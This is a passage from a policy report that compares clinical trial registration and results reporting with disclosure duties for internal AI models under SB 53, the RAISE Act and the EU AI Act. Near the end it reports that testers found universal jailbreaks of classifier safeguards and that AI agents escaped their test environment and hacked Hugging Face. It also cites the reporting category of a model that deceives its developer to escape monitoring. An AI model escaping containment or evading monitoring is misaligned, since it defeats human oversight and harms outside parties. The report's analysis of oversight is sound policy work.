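Experience mattered even more. The sponsors with the most registered trials had almost 12 times the smallest sponsors' odds of reporting on time. A large drug company has staff whose job is to meet these deadlines, while a hospital doctor who runs one trial may not know they exist. The leading AI developers are more like the drug company, so medicine's average compliance rate may understate their ability to meet a deadline, though not necessarily their willingness.

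### Why sponsors miss the deadline

When the FDA published its count, it blamed companies for suppressing results. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies far too often keep unfavourable results secret and owe the public those results regardless of the effect on their share price. Turner and colleagues' findings make this easy to believe, at least for the period before the law.

Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who advise on these rules, accept in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* that a few sponsors may hide bad results, but say that in their experience most failures come from staff turnover, missed dates and confusion over whose job it was to report. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. Lawyers in this field have an interest in presenting the companies they work with favorably. Still, their explanation fits two findings better than Makary's does. Experienced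 sponsors comply much more often than inexperienced ones, and government institutes, which have no share price to protect, have a poor record.

The compliance rates above can't settle this because they count missing results without showing what those results were. Turner and colleagues could compare good and bad results only because the FDA already held both. If 30% of results were missing because sponsors forgot to file them, doctors would have less evidence but wouldn't be misled much about how well drugs work, whereas they would be if the missing results came from failed trials.

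Many universities were poorly organised. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey published in 2018, found that only 43% of academic organisations had a policy on registering trials and 35% had one on reporting results. Some were better prepared for the Final Rule than others.

### How often the FDA has acted

For more than a decade after the 2007 Act, the FDA took no public action to enforce it. In 2019, DeVito and colleagues found no record of enforcement, although they estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines. That is about $1.6 million for each of the 2,487 trials in breach. An FDA policy analyst told them in May 2018 that the agency wanted "voluntary compliance" and would concentrate on riskier trials and repeat offenders.

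The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance to Acceleron Pharma on 27 April 2021. The agency's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists every notice since then, and the number of cases falls steeply at each step towards a fine.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Reminders sent on 30 March 2026 | More than 2,200, about more than 3,000 trials |
| Pre-notices, 2013 to April 2026 | 232 |
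| Formal notices of noncompliance, April 2021 to July 2026 | 8 |
| Fines, to July 2026 | 0 |

The eight formal notices would cover fewer than three in every thousand of the 3,000 trials in the March mailing, even if all eight had gone to sponsors of those trials. Most of the recipients were small companies or individual doctors. The list includes a response letter for six of the eight notices, dated three and a half to ten months after the notice.

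None of the dated notices is from 2025. The FDA sent one to Mezzion Pharma in January 2026. An undated notice is probably later, because it appears above that one in a list that otherwise runs from newest to oldest. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the agency sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October. If those letters were formal notices, the FDA has issued at least ten in all, and probably four in 2026, more than in any earlier year, though the earlier counts were very low.

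The March reminders reached many more sponsors than all the earlier warnings combined, but they carried no penalty. Some seem to have gone to sponsors with valid certificates of delay or with results still in quality checks, according to Citeline, which sells information services to drug companies. Receiving a reminder therefore didn't prove that a sponsor had broken the law.

The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines formally petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and fine sponsors that ignored them, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The FDA created a public dashboard of pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement.

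The pre-notices may work better than the shortage of fines suggests. Only eight of the 232 had led to a formal notice by April 2026, perhaps because most recipients posted their results once the FDA wrote to them, or perhaps because the FDA did not pursue some of the cases. Either way, the FDA sent only about 18 pre-notices a year.

### What raises compliance

A legal duty to report seems to make a large difference even with little enforcement. *Seamless trials in oncology* compares phase 1 cancer trials, which the law exempts, with similarly designed trials that combine phases 1 and 2, which the law can cover. Sponsors had posted results for 55% of the 489 combined trials and 17% of the 562 phase 1 trials. The combined trials also test whether a drug works, so their sponsors may have had other reasons to report, but that probably doesn't explain all of a threefold difference.

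The journals' rule produced the fastest change of all and cost the public almost nothing. It worked because editors controlled publication, which researchers wanted, and could check the register before agreeing to consider an article. They could apply the rule to every submission, so a researcher who ignored it was almost certain to be rejected. A sponsor that ignores the FDA's deadline, by contrast, risks a large fine that the agency has never imposed. An equivalent for AI would need someone with similar control over something developers want. Journals would have less control over developers, who can publish test results on their own websites.

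Public league tables of sponsors cost little and need no legal power. *The TrialsTracker*, an automated tool from 2016, searched for the results of 25,927 trials completed since 2006 and found none for 45.2% of them. It ranked sponsors by name, and Sanofi had the most missing results, for 285 of its 435 trials (66%). An automated search can miss results published somewhere unexpected, so figures like these are more useful for deciding which sponsors to investigate than for proving that results were never published.

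A later tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, uses the Final Rule's definitions. It lists each overdue trial, how many days overdue it is and an estimate of the fines the government could have imposed. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs the tracker because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. The institute was still updating it weekly in November 2026.

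There's little evidence that this tracker has had much effect on its own. DeVito and colleagues built it and had it running in 2018, but the share of trials reporting on time stayed flat from July 2018 to September 2019. Compliance might have fallen without the tracker, though, and fourteen months is a short test. To rank sponsors, the tracker also needs a complete list of the trials each must report. It gets this list from compulsory registration, so it couldn't replace a legal duty to register.

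Funders can make reporting a condition of funding. The NIH adopted such a policy in 2016 for the trials it funds, with requirements like those of the Final Rule. Before then, NIH-funded trials did only a little better than other government and academic trials. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, 8.1% of NIH-funded trials reported results on time, compared with 5.7% of the others, and 38.9% reported at any time, compared with 27.7%. These figures mainly show that public funding without a firm condition didn't secure prompt reporting. The policy took effect in the same month as the Final Rule, so their effects are hard to separate.

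DeVito and colleagues believed that compliance would improve only when regulators routinely imposed fines. This is plausible, particularly for large companies that already have the staff to comply. Fines would have less effect on a doctor who doesn't know the rule exists, and none on a sponsor that has gone out of business. The FDA has never collected one, so nobody can say how much difference fines would make, and AI regulators can't learn from medicine what a well-enforced reporting law achieves.

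### Prediction models that researchers register and don't publish

The legal duty to report doesn't cover observational studies, including most studies of clinical prediction models. These models estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease from information such as age, blood tests or scans. The studies resemble AI evaluations more closely than drug trials do, because researchers run a model on data and measure its accuracy. If the result is disappointing, they can abandon the study, and no patient will have undergone a treatment for it.

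*Planned but ever published?* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2024) found 928 of these studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov between 2000 and March 2022. Searches by registration number and with a machine-learning tool found at least one matching article for 137 of them, or 14.8%.

That raw figure is unfairly low, because about half of the studies were registered in 2020 or later and many were still recruiting patients. White and colleagues therefore used methods that account for right censoring, the problem described earlier in which some delays aren't over yet. They estimated that 2.8% of studies had a published article within two years of starting, 12.3% within five years and about 27% within ten.

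These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for drug trials. White and colleagues counted journal articles and measured time from the start of a study, while the compliance studies counted results on a register and measured time from the end. The search may also have missed articles that didn't mention a registration number. Even so, missed articles couldn't plausibly raise the figure of 27% after ten years close to the 64% or 70% for trials legally required to report results.

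*Registered Trials on Artificial Intelligence Conducted in Emergency Department*, a smaller study, found a similar pattern among 146 registered studies of AI in emergency and intensive care. By January 2021, 10 had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 69 were complete, so the rate among those was at most about 14%. Some researchers will have published in journals instead, and many probably had no duty to post results.

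White and colleagues suggest that some of the missing prediction studies failed for lack of suitable data and that others gave disappointing results, but the register doesn't show which studies had which problem. Almost 15% of the records had an "unknown" status, which the site assigns when a study has passed its planned end date or gone two years without an update. A study that never started and one that was finished but gave disappointing results can both end up with this status. To distinguish them, a register would have to require researchers to file a closing entry for every study, even if only to report that it never took place.

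## How trial registration is gamed and what it has achieved

A sponsor can register a trial, post its results on time and still mislead readers. The researchers may register the trial too late or too vaguely to be held to a plan. They may also change the entry afterwards, or depart from it in the published paper without saying so.

All of this gives researchers room to decide what to report after they have seen the data. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures k independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck. The chance that at least one of them looks significant is

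1 − 0.95^k

which is 23% for five outcomes and 40% for ten. Real outcomes tend to move together, so the true figures are usually lower, but a researcher who can choose freely among measures and dates will still find too many successes. Naming one primary outcome in advance, and sticking to it, brings the chance back to 5%.

Two studies compared published trials with their register entries. *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) covers trials in three medical fields from leading journals. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a random sample of trials from a much wider search.

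| | Mathieu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 323 | 559 |
| Not registered | 89 (28%) | 4 (1%) |
| Registered after the trial ended | 45 (14%) | 92 (16%) |
| Primary outcome missing or unclear | 39 (12%) | 74 (13%) |
| Registered after the end and unclear | 3 (1%) | – |
| Clear outcome, registered before the end | 147 (46%) | 389 (70%) |
| Of these, different primary outcome in the paper | 46 (31%) | 130 (33%) |

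Almost all trials in the later study were registered, but late entries, vague entries and changed outcomes were about as common as before. The comparison is rough because the samples cover different journals and fields. Only 101 of the 323 earlier trials (31%) and 259 of the 559 later ones (46%) passed every check.

### Registering after the trial has begun

The table counts a trial as registered late only if researchers registered it after it had ended. The journals set an earlier deadline, the first enrolment, because researchers who register halfway through may already know which outcomes look promising.

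Compliance with this deadline has improved. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency* found that, for trials on ClinicalTrials.gov led by German university hospitals, researchers registered 33% in advance among those that began in 2006 and 75% among those that began in 2018.

An editor can catch late registration by comparing the registration date with the trial's start date, but researchers can take a rejected paper to another journal. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that were submitted between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Researchers had registered 146 of them late, with a median delay of 193 days, and 23 not at all. Journals published 155 of the 176, and 96 of those papers appeared in journals that claimed to follow the same rule on advance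 registration as The BMJ. Only about a sixth of the 155 papers disclosed the problem.

Asking the authors doesn't help much. *The BMJ* asks whether a trial was prospectively registered, and of the 72 late registrants who answered, 60 incorrectly said that it was. Some may have misunderstood the question.

A sponsor can also change the start date in a trial's registry entry. If researchers enrol the first patient in March and register the trial in June, later changing the start date to July makes the registration look on time. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* (Holst and Carlisle, 2024) found this pattern in 235 of 11,908 trials registered in 2015. That is 2% of the total, but almost 4% of the trials that appeared to have been registered on time.

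Holst and Carlisle found these trials by writing software that downloads every past version of an entry. They had no proof of intent, and start dates in the register change for many innocent reasons. But sponsors made two-thirds of these changes after the trial had finished, when they should have known the real date for a long time. Researchers had published papers on 113 of the trials. None mentioned the change, and 12 explicitly described the trial as prospectively registered.

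People who combine the results of many trials have begun to filter trials by registration date. In *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*, reviewers of COVID-19 evidence cleared 109 trials, marked 51 for exclusion because of late or missing registration, and put 28 on hold. Sixteen of the excluded trials had been registered no more than 30 days after they started. A strict filter will therefore remove some trials whose researchers were merely slow with paperwork, though it also gives researchers a reason to register on time.

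### Vague primary outcomes

An entry that gives the primary outcome as "improvement in depression" leaves open which questionnaire the researchers will use, how much improvement counts and when they will measure it. If they use three questionnaires on four dates, they can choose any of the 12 results and still match the entry.

*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* examined 413 registered trials with a primary outcome in the published paper. For 55 of them (13%), the original registry entry was too vague to compare with the paper. The share was 9% in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covers trials in gastroenterology and liver disease.

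Vagueness also makes other evasions look rarer than they are. In the sample of 413 trials, the published primary outcome clearly differed from the registered one in 109 (26%). Researchers may also have switched outcomes in some of the 55 trials with vague entries, but those entries are too vague to check. If they switched in all 55, the true share would be 40%. A sponsor that wants to avoid being accused of switching is therefore better off with a vague entry than a precise one, unless someone penalises vagueness too.

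Registering vague outcomes should be the easiest evasion to prevent, because anyone who reads the entry can see the problem on the day it arrives, while the researchers can still fix it. For trials that have already finished, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) suggests adding a note to the published paper that the outcomes were inadequately specified.

### Changing the registered outcome

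Registers let sponsors edit their entries because plans change for good reasons. A blood test may turn out to be unreliable, or patients may drop out faster than expected.

If a researcher edits the registry entry to match the results, a reader who checks only the current version, and not the public change history, will see no discrepancy. The registration date stays the same after an edit, so an outcome added much later can look as if it was there from the start. *Adherence to the ICMJE's prospective registration* found that in 19 of 346 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov (5%), researchers had submitted the "original" primary outcome at least 30 days after the official registration date.

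To catch edits made to a registry entry after the trial began, a checker has to use the last version from before then, but many don't. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a systematic review of 89 articles that compared plans with papers, found that 15 used the most recent version of the entry and 35 didn't report which version they used. Articles that used the most recent version seemed to find fewer changed primary outcomes than those that used the original. Sponsors editing entries to fit their papers would explain this, but the difference could also be due to chance.

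Some trials have more than one plan. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol (the detailed plan of a trial). The researchers could probably have pointed to a document that supported whichever outcomes they published. The systematic review suggests making one public document the official version and having the others refer to it.

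### Switching outcomes in the published paper

Outcome switching is when researchers report a different primary (main) outcome from the one they registered, without saying so. The systematic review gives the example of a trial of an ultrasound treatment for tremor. The trial was registered mainly as a test of safety, with the severity of complications as the primary outcome and a tremor score as a secondary one. In the paper, the primary outcome was the change in tremor after three months, which measures whether the treatment worked.

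Across 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, the review estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% have at least one in a secondary outcome. The articles' results varied so widely that another article of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68% for primary outcomes. The review was meant to count only undisclosed changes, but most of the articles didn't report whether researchers had disclosed them. In the articles that did report this, researchers had disclosed a change in 4% to 19% of the studies with a changed outcome.

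It's less clear how much of this is deliberate. Mathieu and colleagues could work out the effect of the change in 23 trials, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result. But the later review pooled 671 discrepancies and found that only 49% to 66% did. Careless errors would presumably favour significance about half the time, so the pooled figure suggests a lot of carelessness and a modest bias. Industry-funded studies were also less likely than others to have a discrepancy. As with late results, the large companies seem to be better organised than the academics.

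Careless departures from a trial's registered plan still do harm, because they make deliberate ones harder to spot. When a third of papers depart from their plans, a changed outcome isn't enough to make an editor suspicious.

### How journals answered the COMPare letters

Goldacre and colleagues tried to correct papers that had switched outcomes, whereas most researchers who study the practice count the cases and publish a percentage. For six weeks in late 2015, their COMPare project checked every trial in five leading medical journals against its pre-trial protocol or, if none was public, its register entry. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes. COMPare accepted any change that the authors had declared.

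Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. This was a strict test, because the trials had 12 planned secondary outcomes on average and leaving out one was enough to fail. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) did not report a planned primary outcome at all. Authors also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial.

The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

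| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, online at once |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online at once |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that it didn't have space for every outcome, and that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan. COMPare's trained checkers needed between one and seven hours per trial to do that. *JAMA* also mentioned limited space, but that doesn't easily explain why its papers left out planned outcomes while including so many unplanned ones. It considered errors in register entries mainly the responsibility of the people who run the registers, and told the team that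 its letters were repetitive and lacked detail. The team rewrote the later letters with full details, but *JAMA* published none of those either.

The strongest defence came from the editors of *Annals*, who argued that plans can be wrong and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". That is fair about science in general, but COMPare objected only to undeclared changes. The editors also preferred protocols to register entries, which they called vague and often outdated. None of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so readers couldn't apply the editors' preferred test. Under four of the five letters, the editors warned against relying on COMPare's assessments, and after that no author responded to the criticism of their outcomes.

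Goldacre and colleagues were a party to the dispute they were judging, so their account of the editors' mistakes calls for some caution. But they published every coding sheet, and the trial authors and editors had good reason to look for errors. The team accepts that it made two errors among the 756 discrepancies.

The letters led to one formal correction of a trial's outcomes, in *The BMJ*. *Annals* corrected a statement about data sharing and later began to require protocols for publication, which it said it had already planned to do. COMPare had hoped to continue, but stopped because of the workload and the rejections.

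### Reports that are complete but uninformative

Sponsors can also publish every trial and result in a way that hides what they found. The clearest example is Turner and colleagues' 2022 update of *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. The update compared journal articles on newer antidepressants with the FDA's reviews of the same trials.

Two trials of the drug desvenlafaxine failed to show a significant benefit. Researchers published them in a single article that pooled the patients and handled dropouts differently from the planned analysis. They reported the significant pooled result in the abstract and the two separate, non-significant results on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials using the planned method, the benefit was small and could easily have been due to chance.

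A tracker that counts missing results would mark both trials as published. Spotting the problem requires the original analysis plan and enough statistical knowledge to see why the choice of method matters. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how common the problem is. It affected two of the 15 negative trials in the update, compared with six that researchers never published.

A milder version is to publish numbers that don't let readers calculate the planned result. One hepatitis C trial registered the change in the amount of virus in patients' blood as an outcome. The paper gave the average amount at the start, but afterwards only the share of patients whose virus had fallen below a detectable level. Nobody can calculate the average change from those figures, though the journal told reporters that they conveyed the change.

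### Whether registration changed the results

If registration stops researchers from picking their best outcome, positive results should become rarer. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

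Researchers had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. Without a declared primary outcome, the researchers might have presented that measure as the main finding, and the share of positive trials might hardly have fallen.

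But the dates don't fit this explanation very well. "Registered" here means registered before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their researchers can't have registered them there in advance. One of those 18 trials was positive, compared with one of the seven that began in 2000 or later, so results were just as poor in trials that started before the register existed. Registering partway through a trial could still have committed researchers to an outcome before they saw the final data, but that is a weaker constraint than registering in advance, which is usually credited with the drop.

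A shift towards outcomes that are harder to improve explains little of the fall in positive results. Many of the earlier trials did measure blood pressure, weight or the state of the arteries, which are easier to improve than survival. But by a rough sorting of the listed outcomes, 7 of the 14 earlier trials that measured deaths, strokes, heart attacks or similar events were positive, against 1 of 21 later ones.

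Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo barely changed, so tougher comparison drugs weren't the cause. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also much more closely involved in running the later trials. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so it's impossible to separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show cause and effect.

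A success rate of 8% is also low for large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment. The fall from 57% to 8% is a good reason to suspect that researchers used to choose their outcomes, but it doesn't reliably measure what registration achieved.

Turner and colleagues' update gives better evidence, because the FDA's verdicts provide an independent check. It covers 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Half were negative, about the same share as for the older drugs. Researchers published 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%) in line with the FDA's verdict, up from 11% for the older drugs by the update's slightly different count.

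Drugs still looked more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files. The journals exaggerated the standardized effect size by 0.10 for older drugs and 0.05 for newer ones. Because the newer drugs also had smaller true effects, the exaggeration fell less in relative terms, from about 32% to 21%. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration disappeared for the newer drugs.

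In the update's list of trials, eight of the 15 negative trials have a registration number. Researchers published all eight, although two appeared only in the misleading pooled article, and published just one of the seven without a number. This pattern would be expected if registration makes it hard to leave a trial unpublished. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may mostly reflect that drug's history. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants could also have made companies more open, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

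*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against its rival Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. In three trials with other funding, Effexor did better in one. Across all the drugs studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective in trials that involved its manufacturer than in trials of the same drugs that didn't.

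If sponsors' drugs look better because sponsors leave bad trials unpublished, registration should reduce that advantage. Oostrom found that the advantage was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published before the journals' 2005 registration rule took effect and about 0.07 afterwards. It was roughly zero in registered trials and 0.19 in unregistered ones, though that difference is statistically weaker. Measurable differences in trial design explained almost none of the advantage, while missing publications seemed to explain most of it. Reporting laws and publishing habits were changing over the same years, so the whole decline can't be attributed to registration.

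If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, the results that sponsors post on the register should pile up just past the 5% threshold. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) found no such pile-up overall in the drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. It did find a suspicious jump at the threshold in smaller companies' phase 3 trials, the large final tests before approval. Significant results were also more common in phase 3 than in phase 2. For large companies, this was almost entirely because they had sensibly dropped the drugs that did badly in phase 2. For small companies, part of the excess remained unexplained. These findings are fairly good news about the posted results, but the test can't detect results that sponsors never posted.

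Based on these studies, registration probably reduced bias, mostly by making trials harder to hide. The evidence that it stopped researchers from switching outcomes is much weaker, because the rate of switching seems to have barely changed from about one in three.

### What makes a registered plan binding

A plan constrains researchers only if it's specific enough for them to break. For a primary outcome, it has to name the measure, the date and the method of analysis. The method matters because, in the desvenlafaxine article, a different way of handling dropouts helped turn two failures into a success.

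The entry also needs timestamps that the sponsor doesn't control. The registration date is reliable because the register records when an entry arrives. But the sponsor supplies the date of the first patient, so Blanco and colleagues took that date from the manuscripts instead of the register. Ideally, someone other than the sponsor would hold a record of when the study began. This would be harder for an AI evaluation, which a developer can run in private without patients or hospitals.

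A public change history lets sponsors make honest corrections to their plans while keeping the original available, but it has to be easy to search. Entries in Holst and Carlisle's sample had up to 180 versions, and ClinicalTrials.gov offered no simple way to download them in bulk. Software can now find a changed date in thousands of trials, but COMPare's checkers needed hours to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same outcome.

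So someone has to compare the plan with the report, and medicine has mostly left this to volunteers. In one trial that the systematic review describes, researchers sent peer reviewers details of each study's registration, and it made no detectable difference. *Discrepancy review* tested having a journal assign one reviewer specifically to compare the manuscript with its registration. It was a feasibility study, so it can't show whether this reduces switching. Journals could make the comparison with less work than COMPare did, because they can ask authors to explain an apparent discrepancy before accepting the paper.

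It matters even more that whoever compares the plan with the results can withhold something the sponsor wants. The FDA receives the protocol before a trial starts and decides afterwards whether the company may sell the drug, which is why Turner and colleagues could use its files as the standard. Some journals have a similar arrangement, called Registered Reports, in which they review the plan before the study begins and provisionally agree to publish the paper whatever the result. This removes much of the incentive to switch outcomes, since researchers no longer need a positive finding to get published. By late 2021 more than 300 journals offered Registered Reports, but few of the major medical journals did.

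## What AI developers must already disclose about internal models

The FDA can compare a trial's plan with its results because sponsors must file both. AI developers file much less with governments, but since 2025 several laws have required them to disclose something about models that only their staff can use. As of early December 2026, the rules in California and the European Union are in force, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies on voluntary testing.

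### The duties in force or about to start

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

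A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report.

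The law also requires two kinds of confidential report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a portal for both reports.

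When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's text but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the penalty for repeat violations. Under the New York law, developers need the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than quarterly, whereas California lets them set any "reasonable schedule" themselves.

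New York also requires large developers to register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its portal on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A company's entry gives its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, but doesn't list its models.

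In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A Code of Practice explains how companies that sign it can meet the duties for the most powerful models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the Act and the Code with the two state laws and a federal bill. The fines in the table's EU rows come from Article 101 of the Act as adopted in 2024.

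| Duty | Trigger | Internal models covered? | What the developer reports | Recipient | Public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: framework | Being a large developer | Yes | How it manages catastrophic risk | Own website | Yes, with redactions | $1 million per violation; in New York, $3 million for repeats |
| California and New York: transparency report | Giving outsiders a new model to use | No | Intended uses, risk assessments and results in summary | Own website | Yes, with redactions | Same |
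| California and New York: internal-use summary | Every three months, or another schedule | Yes | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | State office | No | Same |
| California and New York: incident report | A critical safety incident | Yes | Date, description and whether internal use was involved | State office | No | Same |
| New York: registration | Developing or operating a frontier model in the state | The company registers, not the model | Identity, owners and contacts | State office | List of developers | $1,000 a day |
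| EU: safety framework | Preparing to market a high-risk general-purpose model | Partly | High-level description of risk processes | EU AI Office | Summaries at most | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU: model report | Placing the model on the market | Usually not | Detailed evaluations and capabilities | EU AI Office | Summaries at most | Same |
| EU: incident report | A serious incident | Yes | What happened, within 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | No | Same |
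| US federal: testing | The developer's consent | If the developer offers them | Whatever the two sides agree | Federal testers | Rarely | None |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to 0.01% of that for a first violation in either state, but up to 3% in the EU. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement that developers publish internal-use assessments.

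An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that audits start only in 2028, partly because there are few qualified auditors yet.

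### Federal testing and the threat to state laws

No federal law requires developers to disclose their internal models. Anthropic and OpenAI have let government testers in the US and UK try non-public versions of classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards on almost any request. The companies used the results to strengthen the filters. This testing was voluntary, and the companies chose what to offer.

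The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and the model itself. Kwon and Casper point out that its main sanction is a ban on releasing models whose developers haven't complied. That ban would not penalize a company that kept its model in-house.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has also opposed state regulation of frontier AI, which it fears will slow development. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a Justice Department task force targets California's laws, among others. KPMG warns that the administration could use Executive Order 14365 to challenge some state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

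### How internal models slip past the rules

The most informative disclosure duties begin at release. Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and they exclude access given mainly for development or evaluation. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before any partner could. SB 53 required no transparency report during that time, and giving METR access for testing didn't trigger the requirement. If Anthropic had never deployed the model, SB 53 would not have required a report at all.

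The EU rules have a similar weakness. A company must write a detailed model report when it places a model on the market, so for an internal model, regulators mainly see the general framework. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but it defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use. Kwon and Casper argue that this leaves the boundary between research and use unclear. A model that runs experiments for its developer is part of research and also in daily use, and the company has an interest in calling it research.

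The state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law says how much use is extensive. A company could measure it by the number of staff using the model, the hours of use or how much work depends on the model, and reach different answers.

Internal models also change without a new version number. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February, while connecting it to more tools. By March it may be much more capable, although no single update met the company's own definition of a material change. The next quarterly summary will arrive on time but may still describe the January assessment.

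The hardest problem for regulators is finding out what to ask about. To demand documents on a model, an agency needs to know that the model exists, how much computing went into it and what staff use it for. It can learn much of this about a released model from customers, researchers and the press, but for an internal model it depends on the developer or a whistleblower. New York's register will show the state which companies to ask, but not which models they have.

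Each quarter, developers must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they don't have to name the models, say when staff got access or give benchmark scores. They can't simply skip assessments, because they must follow a framework that covers internal use, though they have a lot of freedom over how often they do them and how much they write. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

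The revenue threshold also exempts any start-up that trains a frontier model but sells nothing. Such a company doesn't have to publish a framework or send internal-use summaries, even though its public record would be the furthest behind its internal models.

Incident reporting rules cover internal models in principle, but their threshold is high. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. New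 York has a shorter reporting deadline but uses the same definition, so the hack wouldn't have been reportable there either.

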